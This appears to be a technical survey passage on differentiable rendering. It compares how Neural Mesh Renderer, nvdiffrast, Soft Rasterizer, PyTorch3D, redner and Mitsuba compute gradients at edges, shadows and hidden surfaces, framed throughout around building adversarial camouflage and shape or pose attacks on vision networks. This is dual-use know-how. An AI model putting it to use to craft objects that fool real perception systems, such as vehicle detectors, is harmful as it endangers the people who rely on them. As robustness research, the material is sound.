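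The lighting is a single multiplication. With ambient intensity $l^a$, directional intensity $l^d$, a unit vector $n^d$ for the light's direction, and the face's normal $n$, the lit colour is

$$I_{\text{lit}} = \big(l^a + (n^d \cdot n)\,l^d\big)\,I$$

For style transfer, the paper set the ambient and directional light intensities to 0.5 each, so a face turned straight towards the light keeps its full colour and a face edge-on to the light keeps half. The formula leaves out gloss, as well as the shadows and reflected light that rasterizers normally omit. A camouflage attack that optimizes a vehicle's paint through this renderer uses the same colour blocks and lighting unless its developers replace them.

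### nvdiffrast's four operations

nvdiffrast is a library of building blocks, and NVIDIA's documentation notes that it has no built-in cameras, lights or materials. The user assembles a renderer from four operations and writes the rest in ordinary PyTorch code.

Rasterization records which triangle each pixel shows, how deep it lies, and two numbers $u$ and $v$ that locate the visible point within the triangle. Interpolation then mixes the values stored at the triangle's corners:

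$$A = u\,A_0 + v\,A_1 + (1-u-v)\,A_2$$

If $A$ is a position in the texture, the texture operation looks up the colour there. The user's own code can apply lighting at this stage, and antialiasing comes last.

The operations before antialiasing supply the interior term. When a vertex moves, $u$ and $v$ change at each pixel the triangle covers, which changes the texture position and therefore the colour. Each operation has an analytic derivative, so nvdiffrast's gradient includes the colour change from a pattern sliding under a pixel, while Neural Mesh Renderer's does not.

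nvdiffrast's texture operation can also filter the texture. From a distance, one image pixel may cover hundreds of texture pixels, and a simple lookup reads only the four nearest the image pixel's centre. The gradient is exact for that lookup, but only those four texture pixels receive any of it. nvdiffrast can instead read from mipmaps, which are progressively smaller copies of the texture, and spread the gradient over the area the image pixel covers.

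Laine and colleagues tested this by recovering a sphere's texture from images taken at distances between 1.5 and 50 units. The recovered texture scored 32.9 decibels for similarity to the original with mipmaps and 25.6 without them, so leaving them out made the squared error about five times as large. An attacker who averages over near and far views faces the same problem, although this test only matched images and did not try to fool a network.

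### Blending across a silhouette

nvdiffrast uses antialiasing, which normally smooths jagged edges, to make colour depend continuously on vertex position. It compares each pixel with its horizontal and vertical neighbours to find pairs that show different triangles. For each pair, it takes the triangle nearer the camera and checks whether one of its edges passes between the two pixel centres. It considers only edges steeper than 45 degrees for horizontal pairs and only flatter edges for vertical pairs.

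The edge must also be a silhouette, meaning that it belongs to only one triangle or that its two triangles lie on the same side of it in the image, as happens where a surface turns away from the camera.

When the edge passes these checks, nvdiffrast finds where it crosses the line between the two centres. If the crossing lies inside pixel $B$, some of the colour of its neighbour $A$ blends into $B$:

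$$I_B' = I_B + s\,(I_A - I_B)$$

The weight $s$ is the distance from the pixels' shared border to the crossing. It runs from 0 at the border to 0.5 at the centre of $B$.

In the example, $A$ is the pixel to the left, with colour 1, and $B$ is the pixel that contains the edge. The crossing lies 0.3 beyond the border, so the new colour is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44, which equals the area average. Its derivative is 0.8 when the whole edge moves and 0.4 when only one corner moves. Both match the true values.

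The blend also makes the pixel's colour change smoothly as the edge crosses the pixel's centre, where it previously jumped. If the edge moves past the centre to 0.7, the pixel shows the triangle's colour of 1, and the background blends into it from the right with weight 0.3. The result is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, again the correct average. When the edge is at 0.5, both blends give 0.6.

nvdiffrast's coverage estimate is less exact for slanted edges, because it treats every edge as vertical or horizontal. For a long diagonal edge exactly midway between two pixel centres, Laine and colleagues give the error as an eighth of a pixel, which is 0.1 in brightness at this contrast. The derivative can also be assigned to the wrong pixel. For an edge just steeper than 45 degrees near that midpoint, the true derivative is about 0.4 in each pixel, but the blend assigns 0.8 to one and nothing to the other.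 The total is right, so this matters only if the victim network's gradient differs between the two pixels.

### Silhouettes that nvdiffrast misses

nvdiffrast stores one surface point per pixel, so it can find a silhouette edge only if the triangle that owns the edge covers some pixel's centre. The tutorial *9) Nvidia Diff Rast (NVDR)* works through a failure. Two neighbouring pixels show different triangles, and an edge of the nearer triangle runs between them. But that edge joins a second, tiny triangle on its other side, so it isn't a silhouette. The real silhouette is the far edge of the tiny triangle, which covers no pixel's centre and so never entered the record. nvdiffrast doesn't blend the pair, and the outline gets no gradient there.

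This is common with finely divided meshes, which shape attacks tend to use. A closed mesh with 10,000 vertices has about 20,000 triangles, and roughly half of them face the camera. If the object fills an area of 100 by 100 pixels, there is about one pixel per visible triangle, and less near the outline, where the surface turns away from the camera. NVIDIA recommends rendering at a higher resolution and shrinking the result. Its example uses four times the width and height, or 16 times as many pixels. The tutorial cites another group's test on a rabbit model in which doubling the resolution only partly solved the problem.

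Optimization can still succeed when the renderer misses some edges. Laine and colleagues recovered the shape and colours of a distorted cube from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, in which the average triangle covered about half a pixel. The method failed at 2 by 2 pixels. An attacker should expect worse results than their convergence curves show, because the curves average ten successful runs and exclude those in which the mesh folded through itself, about a quarter of runs at 4 by 4 pixels.

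When two surfaces of a folded mesh cut through each other, the visible boundary between them isn't a triangle edge, so nvdiffrast doesn't blend pixels across it. A vertex attack that pushes a wing mirror into a car door would therefore get no boundary gradient along the line where they meet.

A badly prepared mesh causes the opposite error. If two triangles share a corner but the file lists it as two separate vertices, nvdiffrast treats the edge between the triangles as a silhouette. NVIDIA warns that this slows the program and can produce incorrect gradients.

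### The example pixel in each method

Pidhorskyi and colleagues offer a third approach, which they call EdgeGrad. Like Neural Mesh Renderer, it leaves the sharp image unchanged, which matters for outputs such as depth maps that blending would corrupt. It assumes that every boundary runs exactly along the border between two pixels and gives each pixel half the colour difference as its derivative:

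$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial I_A} + \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial I_B}\right)(I_A - I_B)$$

This is the boundary part of the gradient, where $p$ is the position of the edge. EdgeGrad also handles surfaces that cut through each other. It detects such an intersection between two pixels when the centre of each pixel lies inside the triangle shown at the other.

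The table gives the derivative of three neighbouring pixels as the whole edge in the example moves right:

| Pixel | True derivative | Neural Mesh Renderer, if brightening lowers the loss | Neural Mesh Renderer, if darkening lowers the loss | nvdiffrast | EdgeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour, fully covered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Pixel containing the edge | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
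| Right neighbour, all background | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A vertical edge is the best case for nvdiffrast, so its perfect score here overstates its general accuracy. EdgeGrad gets the total right but splits it evenly, wherever the edge lies within the pixel. Neural Mesh Renderer gets both the total and the split wrong, although every nonzero entry has the correct sign for the movement it describes.

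Even an accurate boundary gradient describes only the effect of small movements. Laine and colleagues tried to recover the pose of a cube with differently coloured faces from a random start. Gradient descent with added noise left an average error of 48.6 degrees over 100 trials, often because the outline matched but the colours were on the wrong faces. When they first used random trials without gradients to find a good starting pose, the error fell to 22.5 degrees. Adding random rotations that swap the cube's faces reduced it to 2.6 degrees. For pose attacks, the starting pose may well matter more than the quality of the boundary gradient.

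### Speed and maintenance

Laine and colleagues timed nvdiffrast on a single NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card. Drawing a 1,024-by-1,024 image and computing its gradients took 2.7 milliseconds for a mesh of 284 triangles and 4.1 milliseconds for one of 308,170. For a mesh of 25,643 triangles, nvdiffrast took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 65 for PyTorch3D and 337 for Soft Rasterizer. The nvdiffrast developers ran this comparison themselves, and their program applied no texture or lighting while the other two computed some shading, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of 25 times or more. At 2.6 milliseconds per image, the 40 views that Athalye and colleagues averaged over in each step for their turtle would take about a tenth of a second to render and differentiate.

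The Neural Mesh Renderer paper reports no timings. Laine and colleagues give none for it either, and say only that it is unsuited to intensive optimization and scales poorly to detailed meshes and high resolutions.

Neural Mesh Renderer's original code runs on Chainer, a machine-learning framework whose developer put it in maintenance-only mode in 2019. There is also a PyTorch port, *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer (CVPR 2018)*. A later optimized version of the port rewrites the forward rasterization but leaves the rest unchanged for compatibility, so its backward pass uses the same approximations.

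nvdiffrast is in better shape. A 2026 package file from the Linux distribution Gentoo installs version 0.4.0, which compiles its graphics-card code during installation instead of at first use. The same file describes the licence as non-commercial, and NVIDIA doesn't accept code contributions from outside, so fixes to the official version depend on the company.

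## How Soft Rasterizer and PyTorch3D compute gradients by blurring triangles

Soft Rasterizer blurs the triangles as it draws them, whereas Neural Mesh Renderer and nvdiffrast keep the image sharp, or nearly sharp, and obtain gradients in other ways. Colours in the blurred image change gradually when an edge moves, so ordinary automatic differentiation works. But the resulting gradient is for the blurred image, and an attacker usually wants to fool a network with a sharp one. PyTorch3D, a library from Meta (then Facebook), includes the same method, with settings that turn the blurring off.

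### Partial coverage

In an ordinary rasterizer, a triangle either covers a pixel's centre or doesn't. Liu, Li and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a number between 0 and 1. For triangle $j$ and pixel $i$, the coverage is

$$D_j^i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\delta_j^i\,\frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance from the pixel's centre to the triangle's nearest edge, and $\delta_j^i$ is +1 if the centre lies inside the triangle and −1 if outside. The coverage is 0.5 on an edge, close to 1 deep inside the triangle and close to 0 far outside it.

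The setting $\sigma$ controls the width of the blur. The coverage is 0.27 at a distance of $\sqrt{\sigma}$ outside the edge, 0.018 at twice that distance, and about 0.0001 at three times. In an earlier version of the method, which drew only silhouettes, Liu and colleagues scaled image coordinates to run from −1 to 1 so that $\sigma$ would not depend on resolution. With the default $\sigma$ of 0.0001, $\sqrt{\sigma}$ is half a percent of the image's width. That is a third of a pixel in the 64-pixel images of their experiments and 1.3 pixels in a 256-pixel image.

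To draw a silhouette, the renderer combines the coverages of all triangles at a pixel:

$$S^i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - D_j^i)$$

For example, coverages of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The formula can leave faint seams where two triangles in a flat sheet share an edge. Each triangle has a coverage of 0.5 there, so the silhouette value is 0.75 even though the sheet has no gap.

### Blending colours by depth

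A colour image also depends on which surface is in front. Soft Rasterizer mixes the colours $C_j$ of all the triangles with the background colour $C_b$:

$$I^i = \sum_j w_j^i C_j^i + w_b^i C_b, \qquad w_j^i = \frac{D_j^i\,e^{z_j^i/\gamma}}{\sum_k D_k^i\,e^{z_k^i/\gamma} + e^{\epsilon/\gamma}}$$

The depth score $z$ runs from 1 at the nearest distance the camera can see to 0 at the farthest. The small constant $\epsilon$ acts as the background's depth score, and $w_b$ is the weight left over for the background.

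The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. If two triangles both cover a pixel fully and their depth scores differ by $\gamma$, the nearer one gets 2.7 times the weight of the other. If the scores differ by $5\gamma$, it gets 148 times the weight. A large $\gamma$ therefore makes surfaces look semi-transparent. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ approach zero, the image approaches that of an ordinary rasterizer.

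### One edge at two values of sigma

Take the example pixel again, with a bright triangle of colour 1 whose edge lies 0.2 pixels to the left of the pixel's centre. In place of the background, put a large dark triangle of colour 0.2 behind it, with a coverage of 1 throughout. Choose $\gamma$ so that the bright triangle's depth factor $e^{z/\gamma}$ is nine times the dark one's. If $D$ is the bright triangle's coverage, the pixel's colour is

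$$I = \frac{9D\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0.2}{9D + 1}$$

The table gives this colour and its derivative as the edge moves right, for the pixel that contains the edge and the next two pixels. Distances are in pixel widths, so $\sigma$ is in squared pixel widths.

| Distance from edge to pixel centre | True area average | True derivative | Colour, σ = 1 | Derivative, σ = 1 | Colour, σ = 0.001 | Derivative, σ = 0.001 |
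|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.20 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |

With $\sigma = 1$, the gradient reaches pixels that the real edge doesn't touch. It is the correct derivative of the blurred image. If the edge moves right by 0.1, the middle pixel brightens by 0.033, close to the predicted 0.036. In the sharp image, the same pixel doesn't change, so the gradient is biased for that image.

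The pixel that contains the edge gets almost no gradient. Liu and colleagues squared the distance to get a sharper falloff, but a squared distance barely changes near zero. When the edge passes exactly through a pixel's centre, the derivative of the coverage is zero.

With $\sigma = 0.001$, the image is sharp and the gradient has vanished. Almost all of the first pixel's colour change happens while the edge is within a tenth of a pixel of its centre. An attacker who lowers $\sigma$ until the image looks sharp therefore gets a zero gradient, as with an ordinary rasterizer.

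A biased gradient can still be useful over longer distances. Liu, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of reconstruction network that Kato, Ushiku and Harada had used with Neural Mesh Renderer, but with Soft Rasterizer as the renderer. With training on silhouettes alone, the average overlap between the reconstructed and true volumes rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Adding a loss on the colour image raised it to 0.65.

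### Gradients for hidden triangles and depth

Every triangle has some weight in the blend, so every triangle can receive a gradient. The derivatives with respect to coverage and depth score are

$$\frac{\partial I^i}{\partial D_j^i} = \frac{w_j^i}{D_j^i}\,(C_j^i - I^i), \qquad \frac{\partial I^i}{\partial z_j^i} = \frac{w_j^i}{\gamma}\,(C_j^i - I^i)$$

Giving a triangle more coverage, or bringing it closer to the camera, moves the pixel's colour towards the triangle's. If the bright triangle in the example covers a pixel completely, the hidden dark triangle still has a weight of 0.1, so the pixel's colour is 0.92 instead of 1. Bringing the dark triangle closer darkens the pixel further. The gradient therefore indicates how the pixel's colour would change if the hidden triangle came to the front.

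Whether this works in practice depends on $\gamma$. *Share With Thy Neighbors* (Monnier, Fisher et al., 2022) lists the defaults as $\gamma = 0.0001$, with near and far limits of 1 and 100 units. With these values, a surface one unit behind another has a depth score about 0.01 lower, a difference of 101 times $\gamma$, so its weight is about $10^{-44}$ of the front surface's. To have a weight of 0.1, as in the example, it would have to be within about 0.02 units of the front surface, or $\gamma$ would have to be 46 times larger. With the default settings, the far side of a car gets no more gradient than it would from Neural Mesh Renderer.

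Liu, Li and colleagues tested Soft Rasterizer by rotating a coloured cube to match a target image, starting from 100 random poses. The average error was 93 degrees with Neural Mesh Renderer and 83 with Soft Rasterizer, compared with 126 for random guessing. Starting with large values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ and reducing them in five steps lowered Soft Rasterizer's error to 64 degrees. A comparable schedule of five image resolutions lowered Neural Mesh Renderer's error to 81 degrees. Even the best average is large, so many runs must have ended far from the target. In a single example with a human body model, Soft Rasterizer moved a completely hidden hand to its correct position within 320 steps, and Neural Mesh Renderer failed.

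### Why the colour blend can block the gradient

Monnier and colleagues wanted to reconstruct objects by comparing colours alone, without outlines to guide the training. They found that vertex positions received almost no gradient through Soft Rasterizer's colour blend. Their explanation uses a single triangle on a black background. With its coverage $D$ and depth score $z$, the pixel's colour is

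$$I = \frac{D\,e^{z/\gamma}}{D\,e^{z/\gamma} + e^{\epsilon/\gamma}}\,C \approx C$$

The triangle's depth factor is so much larger than the background's that coverage hardly affects the pixel's colour. Monnier and colleagues work out a favourable case, where the object is near the far limit and its depth factor is only $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the background's. Even then, with a coverage of 0.01, the triangle contributes 99.5% of the pixel's colour. For an object 2.7 units from the camera, the exponent is about 9,800 instead of 10. The pixel then shows the triangle's full colour wherever the coverage is large enough for the program to count, and small movements of the outline do not change that colour.

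Increasing $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Monnier and colleagues also found. To give that object only nine times the background's weight, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.45. But then a surface one unit behind another would have 98% of the front surface's weight, and the object would look translucent. The user has to adjust $\gamma$, the near and far limits, and the background's depth together.

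Monnier and colleagues replaced the blend with layers. They sort the triangles at each pixel from front to back and compute

$$I = \sum_{\ell} \left[\prod_{k<\ell}(1 - O_k)\right] O_\ell\, C_\ell, \qquad O = \exp\left(\min\left(0, \frac{\nu}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the signed distance to the triangle's edge, positive inside. The opacity $O$ is 1 everywhere inside a triangle and fades outside it. Each layer hides what lies behind it in proportion to its opacity. The single triangle on black now has the colour $O\,C$, so its outline always has a gradient. With the squared distances and $\sigma = 1$ of the earlier example, the three derivatives are 0.31, 0.46 and 0.03, which puts more of the gradient near the edge than Soft Rasterizer does. The method also needs only $\sigma$ instead of five settings.

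The layered method gives hidden triangles no gradient, because a front triangle that covers a pixel has an opacity of 1 and everything behind it has a weight of exactly zero. For an attacker, it suits small changes to a visible outline better than large rotations that bring the back of the object into view.

The experimental evidence for the weakness is less clear than the algebra. When Monnier and colleagues trained a Soft Rasterizer model without outlines, it diverged in all 13 object categories. But the same thing happened with DVR, which doesn't use this blend, so the blend can't be the only reason that colour-only training is hard.

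### PyTorch3D's rasterizer and shaders

*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues, 2020) splits Soft Rasterizer's single program into two parts. The rasterizer finds the triangles that affect each pixel and records their depths and their distances from the pixel's centre. The shader computes a colour for each triangle and combines the colours. Since shaders are ordinary PyTorch code, users can write their own.

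To save time and memory, the rasterizer keeps only the $K$ triangles nearest the camera at each pixel. Ravi and colleagues tested different values of $K$ by training networks to reconstruct shapes from silhouettes. For meshes of about 1,900 vertices, the reconstruction error was 0.317 with $K = 20$ and 0.277 with $K = 50$, and larger values didn't help. For a mesh of 642 vertices, $K = 20$ was enough.

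Despite these results, a list of 50 triangles per pixel can be too short to include hidden surfaces. Suppose an image is 256 pixels wide and shows an object with about one visible triangle per pixel. With the default $\sigma$, the blur extends nearly four pixels, so roughly 50 triangles on the front surface affect each pixel. These fill the list, so the back of the object gets no gradient, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

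The blur radius limits how far beyond its edges a triangle can affect pixels. PyTorch3D's source code gives a formula that matches Soft Rasterizer by placing the cutoff where the coverage has fallen to 0.0001. But PyTorch3D's rasterizer defaults to a blur radius of zero and one triangle per pixel, so a triangle has no effect on pixels whose centres lie outside it.

The choice of shader matters even more. The hard shaders take the colour of the nearest triangle and ignore the recorded distances and depths when they combine colours. A vertex still gets the interior term, but no boundary term. The soft colour shader uses Soft Rasterizer's blend, with $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ both 0.0001 by default. It also returns an opacity for each pixel, computed with the silhouette formula. The table shows which settings let a moving outline affect the gradient:

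| Shader | Rasterizer settings | Gradient from moving outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Any hard colour shader | Any | None |
| Soft colour shader | One triangle, no blur (the defaults) | None in colour; in opacity, only from pixels inside the triangle |
| Soft colour shader, default γ | Many triangles, with blur | In opacity; in colour only if another surface lies just behind the outline |
| Soft colour shader, larger γ | Many triangles, with blur | In opacity, and in colour where another surface lies behind the outline |
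| Soft silhouette shader | Many triangles, with blur | In opacity only |

The soft colour shader's colour gradient is weak because of the problem that Monnier and colleagues identified. In PyTorch3D's blending code, the background's weight has a minimum of $10^{-10}$, far below any coverage that remains after the cutoff. With many triangles and the recommended blur radius, the object's colour therefore barely fades before the cutoff. In a 256-pixel image, the object looks nearly four pixels too large on every side and has an abrupt edge.

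An attacker can avoid this by using the opacity $\alpha$ to blend the render with a background photograph. If $B$ is the photograph's colour, the combined pixel is $\alpha I + (1-\alpha)B$. As the outline moves, $\alpha$ changes gradually, so the gradient reaches the vertices. With a hard shader, blending doesn't help because $\alpha$ is either 0 or 1 and has no gradient.

The library also has a shader that uses a different method, spreading each pixel's colour over its neighbours with a Gaussian blur. The blur's $\sigma$ is in pixels, and the code issues a warning for any value other than 0.5, including the general default of 0.0001.

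A reader who knows only that an attack "used PyTorch3D" therefore can't tell whether its shape or pose gradient included outlines. The introductory recipe in PyTorch3D's *renderer getting started* uses a hard shader, one triangle per pixel and no blur, with a comment that these settings are for visualization. An attacker who copied these settings would get an exact texture gradient but no boundary term. To repeat a shape or pose attack, a reader needs to know the shader, $\sigma$, $\gamma$, the number of triangles per pixel, the blur radius and the camera's near and far limits.

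PyTorch3D can still be installed. Anaconda's *pytorch3d* page lists builds of version 0.7.9 from 28 November 2025, including one for Python 3.13. PyPI (2026) lists the same version under the name easypytorch3d, dated 21 May 2026. That repackaging suggests that 0.7.9 was still the latest release in May, but it isn't evidence that Meta was still developing the library.

### Blurred images in optimization, sharp images in testing

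When an attacker optimizes through a soft shader, the victim network receives the blurred image at every step, so both factors of the chain rule are computed for that image. If the attacker later tests the object in a sharp renderer or a photograph, the network receives an image that the optimization never used.

In the example with $\sigma = 1$, the colour halfway between dark and bright appears about 1.5 pixels beyond the real edge, so the bright object looks too big. The dark triangle behind it also contributes a tenth of the colour where the bright one should hide it. An optimizer could lower the loss by adjusting a hidden part of a car that shows faintly through the door, but that change would have no effect in a sharp image. Averaging over views and lights doesn't prevent this, because every view has the same blur.

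Reducing $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ in stages, as Liu, Li and colleagues did for the cube, makes the later images more like the test image. But it weakens the outline gradient, so the early stages have to bring the shape or pose close to a solution. If the search settles early on a solution that depends on the blur, the gradient in the later stages may be too weak to move it away.

An attacker can measure the mismatch between soft and hard rendering by rendering each candidate object with both shaders and comparing the attack's success rates. This requires one extra forward pass per object and no extra gradient computation. Attacks that change only the texture can use the hard shader alone.

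## How redner and Mitsuba differentiate a path tracer

Soft Rasterizer gets a gradient at outlines by changing the image. A path tracer can estimate the missing boundary term with extra random samples, without changing the image. redner did this in 2018 by placing samples on the edges of triangles. Mitsuba, a research renderer from the Swiss university EPFL, has since used two other methods. It also has a mode that needs less computation but omits the boundary term, and an attacker can easily choose that mode by mistake.

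### Edge sampling in redner

In *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018) estimate the two terms of the derivative separately. For the interior term, redner traces light paths through random points in each pixel and applies automatic differentiation to their colours. For the boundary term, it projects all the meshes onto the image, discards whatever lies outside the camera's view, and keeps the silhouette edges. It then picks one of these edges, with probability proportional to its length in the image, and a random point on that edge.

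To find the colours on the two sides of that point, redner traces two light paths, one starting on each side of the edge at a distance of about $10^{-6}$. It uses the same random numbers for both paths so that much of the noise cancels when it subtracts one colour from the other. The object stays still and only the starting points of the paths differ, so this isn't a finite difference, though it looks like one.

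With $v$ again the speed of the edge at right angles to itself, and $f_u$ and $f_l$ the colours on its two sides, the estimate from $N$ samples is

$$\text{boundary term} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert E_j\rVert}{P(E_j)}\;v_j\,(f_u-f_l)_j$$

Here $\lVert E_j\rVert$ is the length of the chosen edge and $P(E_j)$ is the probability of choosing it. Dividing by $P(E_j)$ keeps edges that redner picks often from being overweighted.

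In the earlier pixel, an edge of length 1 separates colours of 1 and 0.2, and the true derivative is 0.8. If the silhouettes in the whole image have a total length of 4, redner samples this edge a quarter of the time, and each such sample contributes 4 × 1 × 0.8 = 3.2 to the pixel's derivative. The other samples contribute nothing to this pixel. The average is 0.8, so the estimate is unbiased, but single samples have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14.

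Hidden edges need no special treatment. If a nearer surface covers the chosen point, both paths hit that surface and return the same colour, so the sample contributes zero.

Sampling on the edge also avoids an error in Neural Mesh Renderer and its predecessor OpenDR, which compute derivatives from colour differences between pixels. Li tested redner and both rasterizers on a plain surface with a small lamp close to it. When the surface slides sideways under the fixed lamp, the bright spot stays where it is, so the derivative should be zero everywhere except at the surface's outline. redner correctly returned zero around the bright spot, but the two rasterizers gave nonzero derivatives there because the colours differ from pixel to pixel.

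### Shadows and reflected light

A shadow's edge needs a different kind of sample, because the object that casts the shadow may be far from it in the image. redner therefore repeats the edge sampling from each surface point that a light path reaches. For example, a car's silhouette, seen from a point on the road, may cut across a street lamp. redner picks a point on that silhouette and compares the light arriving along two rays on either side of it, one that reaches the lamp and one that hits the car.

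In the earlier street scene, the lamp adds 0.4 to the brightness of the road. Suppose that, seen from one point on the road, the car covers another tenth of the lamp for every centimetre it moves. That point then darkens by 0.04 per centimetre. The edge samples capture this change, which ordinary samples miss, and the chain rule passes it back to the car's vertices. Silhouettes in a glossy reflection work the same way, with the reflecting surface in place of the road.

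Choosing the edges is difficult. The camera has one position, so redner can list the silhouettes seen from it once per image. But a light path can reach any point in the scene, and each point has its own silhouettes. From any given point, most of the edges in a large scene either aren't silhouettes or don't cross anything bright.

redner sorts the edges into two trees, one for the camera's silhouettes and one for all other edges. Each branch of a tree holds a group of edges. Starting with, for example, 16 samples at the root, redner divides them between the two branches at each fork according to a rough estimate of what each branch can contribute. The estimate multiplies the total length of the edges by the inverse of their distance and by an upper limit on how strongly the surface reflects light from that direction. Branches without silhouettes get no samples. At the end redner keeps one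 edge, and picks a point on it where the surface reflects strongly.

Small lamps need a further step because few edges cross them. For these, redner reuses the rays it traced from surface points towards the lamps while rendering the image. It treats each edge as a thin strip, finds the strips that those rays hit, and samples the edges there. Li compared versions of redner with and without these refinements, running each for 24 seconds. Choosing edges by length alone left much more noise in both soft shadows and sharp reflections.

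### What redner assumes and what it costs

Li and colleagues assume that meshes do not intersect each other and that the scene has no point lights or perfect mirrors. Because the meshes do not intersect, the visible surface changes abruptly only at triangle edges.

The other two assumptions rule out point lamps and perfect mirrors, so that there is something to average over. A lamp with some width casts a shadow with a soft border, so the brightness of each road point changes gradually as the car moves. A point lamp's shadow has a sharp border that falls across the road where there is no triangle edge to sample. A perfect mirror similarly shows sharp outlines where the mirror itself has no edges. redner approximates point lamps with small lamps and mirrors with very smooth glossy surfaces. An attacker can therefore approximate hard sunlight or polished chrome, but the noise increases as the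 lamp shrinks or the surface gets smoother.

redner also leaves out fog, smoke and motion blur. And it can return a wrong value if two edges line up exactly as seen from the camera, though Li never observed this in practice.

Li checked redner's gradients against finite differences in three scenes of 32 by 32 pixels, and they agreed to within 1%. redner used 16,000 samples per pixel for one scene and 32,000 for the other two. Finite differences used 1 million and 10 million, respectively, or about 60 and 300 times as many. Optimization needs far fewer samples. In six test scenes with 6 to 30 unknown parameters, redner recovered the right values, including the position of an object visible only through its shadow, with four samples per pixel at each step.

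Li and colleagues report that computing the gradients takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. Their running times ranged from a second to a minute, depending on the precision required. Li later put the time for a 256-by-256 image with four samples per pixel at a few hundred milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds each, the 40 views that Athalye and colleagues averaged over would take 12 seconds per step. nvdiffrast would take about a tenth of a second for 40 views with 16 times as many pixels each. The gap may be smaller now, because redner's developers have sped it up since the paper. They also offer a faster mode that keeps the gradient at visible outlines but computes only local shading, so it omits the light transport that would be an attacker's reason for choosing a path tracer.

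### Reparameterization and warped-area sampling

Finding edges is the slow part of redner's method. Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob (2019) avoided the search by changing the variable of integration so that the edge stays still.

The example pixel shows how this works. Its colour jumps from 1 to 0.2 at $x = p$, and $p$ is currently 0.3. Instead of fixing the sample positions $x$, fix a label $u$ for each sample and let its position depend on the edge:

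$$x = T(u,p) = \begin{cases} u\,p/0.3 & \text{if } u < 0.3 \\ 1-(1-u)(1-p)/0.7 & \text{if } u \ge 0.3\end{cases}$$

At $p = 0.3$ this gives $x = u$, so the image doesn't change. When the edge moves right, the samples to its left spread out and the samples to its right squeeze together, but none of them crosses the edge. The integral gains a factor for the stretching:

$$I(p) = \int_0^1 f(T(u,p))\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial u}\,du$$

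Every sample now keeps its colour, and automatic differentiation finds the change in the stretching factor. A bright sample has a derivative of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 and a dark one has −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. Three of the ten evenly spaced samples are bright and seven are dark, so the average derivative is 0.8, the correct value.

We know where the edge is in this example, but in a real scene the program has to trace extra rays around each ray to detect which surfaces are nearby and how they move. Loubet and colleagues used a heuristic for this. Kato and colleagues note that the method doesn't support perfect mirrors, point lamps, or several boundaries close together. They also note that its gradients are approximate, so the method is biased.

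Bangaru, Li and Durand (2020) put the idea on firmer ground with warped-area sampling. They turned the boundary term into an integral over the area of the pixel with the divergence theorem, which relates what flows across a region's border to what happens inside it:

$$\int_{\text{edge}} v\,(f_u-f_l)\,d\sigma = \iint \nabla\cdot(f\,V)\,dx\,dy$$

Here $V$ is a velocity assigned to every point in the pixel. It must match the edge's motion at the edge, vary smoothly elsewhere, and fall to zero at the pixel's borders. The area integral covers the two sides of the edge separately. For the example pixel, a velocity that rises linearly from 0 at the left border to 1 at the edge and falls linearly back to 0 at the right border gives the same sample values as before, 3.33 and −0.29.

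To find $V$ at a sample, the program averages the motion of the surfaces that the extra rays hit, with much larger weights for rays that pass close to an edge. An average over a fixed number of extra rays only approximates the right velocity, so the usual implementation is biased, even though the 2020 paper has "unbiased" in its title. When Zhang and colleagues rotated a plain sphere about its centre, which doesn't change the image, the reparameterized gradient was not zero.

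The method also adds noise away from the edges. If both sides of the example edge have a colour of 1, moving the edge changes nothing, but the samples still return 3.33 and −1.43, and only their average is zero. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect with a moving wavy rectangle. Reparameterization restored the missing boundary term but made the whole gradient noisier, including parts that plain automatic differentiation had estimated well.

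This noise can make an optimization fail. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the horizontal and vertical position of a knot-shaped object from one image, starting from many positions. The search reached the right position from more starting points with finite-difference gradients from 128 samples per pixel than with reparameterized gradients using 32 extra rays.

### Path replay backpropagation

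Reparameterization and edge sampling deal with moving edges. Differentiating the interior term raises a separate problem because it can take a lot of memory. Automatic differentiation normally stores every step of a calculation so it can work backwards through the steps. A path tracer follows millions of paths, each with several bounces, and redner stores the details of every bounce.

Nimier-David and colleagues (2020) removed the need for this record with radiative backpropagation. Their program takes the victim network's gradient $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ at each pixel and sends it into the scene along light paths, as if the camera were a lamp. At each surface, the program multiplies the gradient by the arriving light to get the derivative for that surface's reflectance. Memory use doesn't grow with path length, but the program has to trace a new path at every bounce to estimate the arriving light,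 which makes long paths slow.

*Path Replay Backpropagation* (Vicini, Speierer and Jakob, 2021) made the running time proportional to path length while keeping memory constant. The method traces each path once and stores only its total brightness. It then retraces the path with the same random numbers, computing the derivatives along the way.

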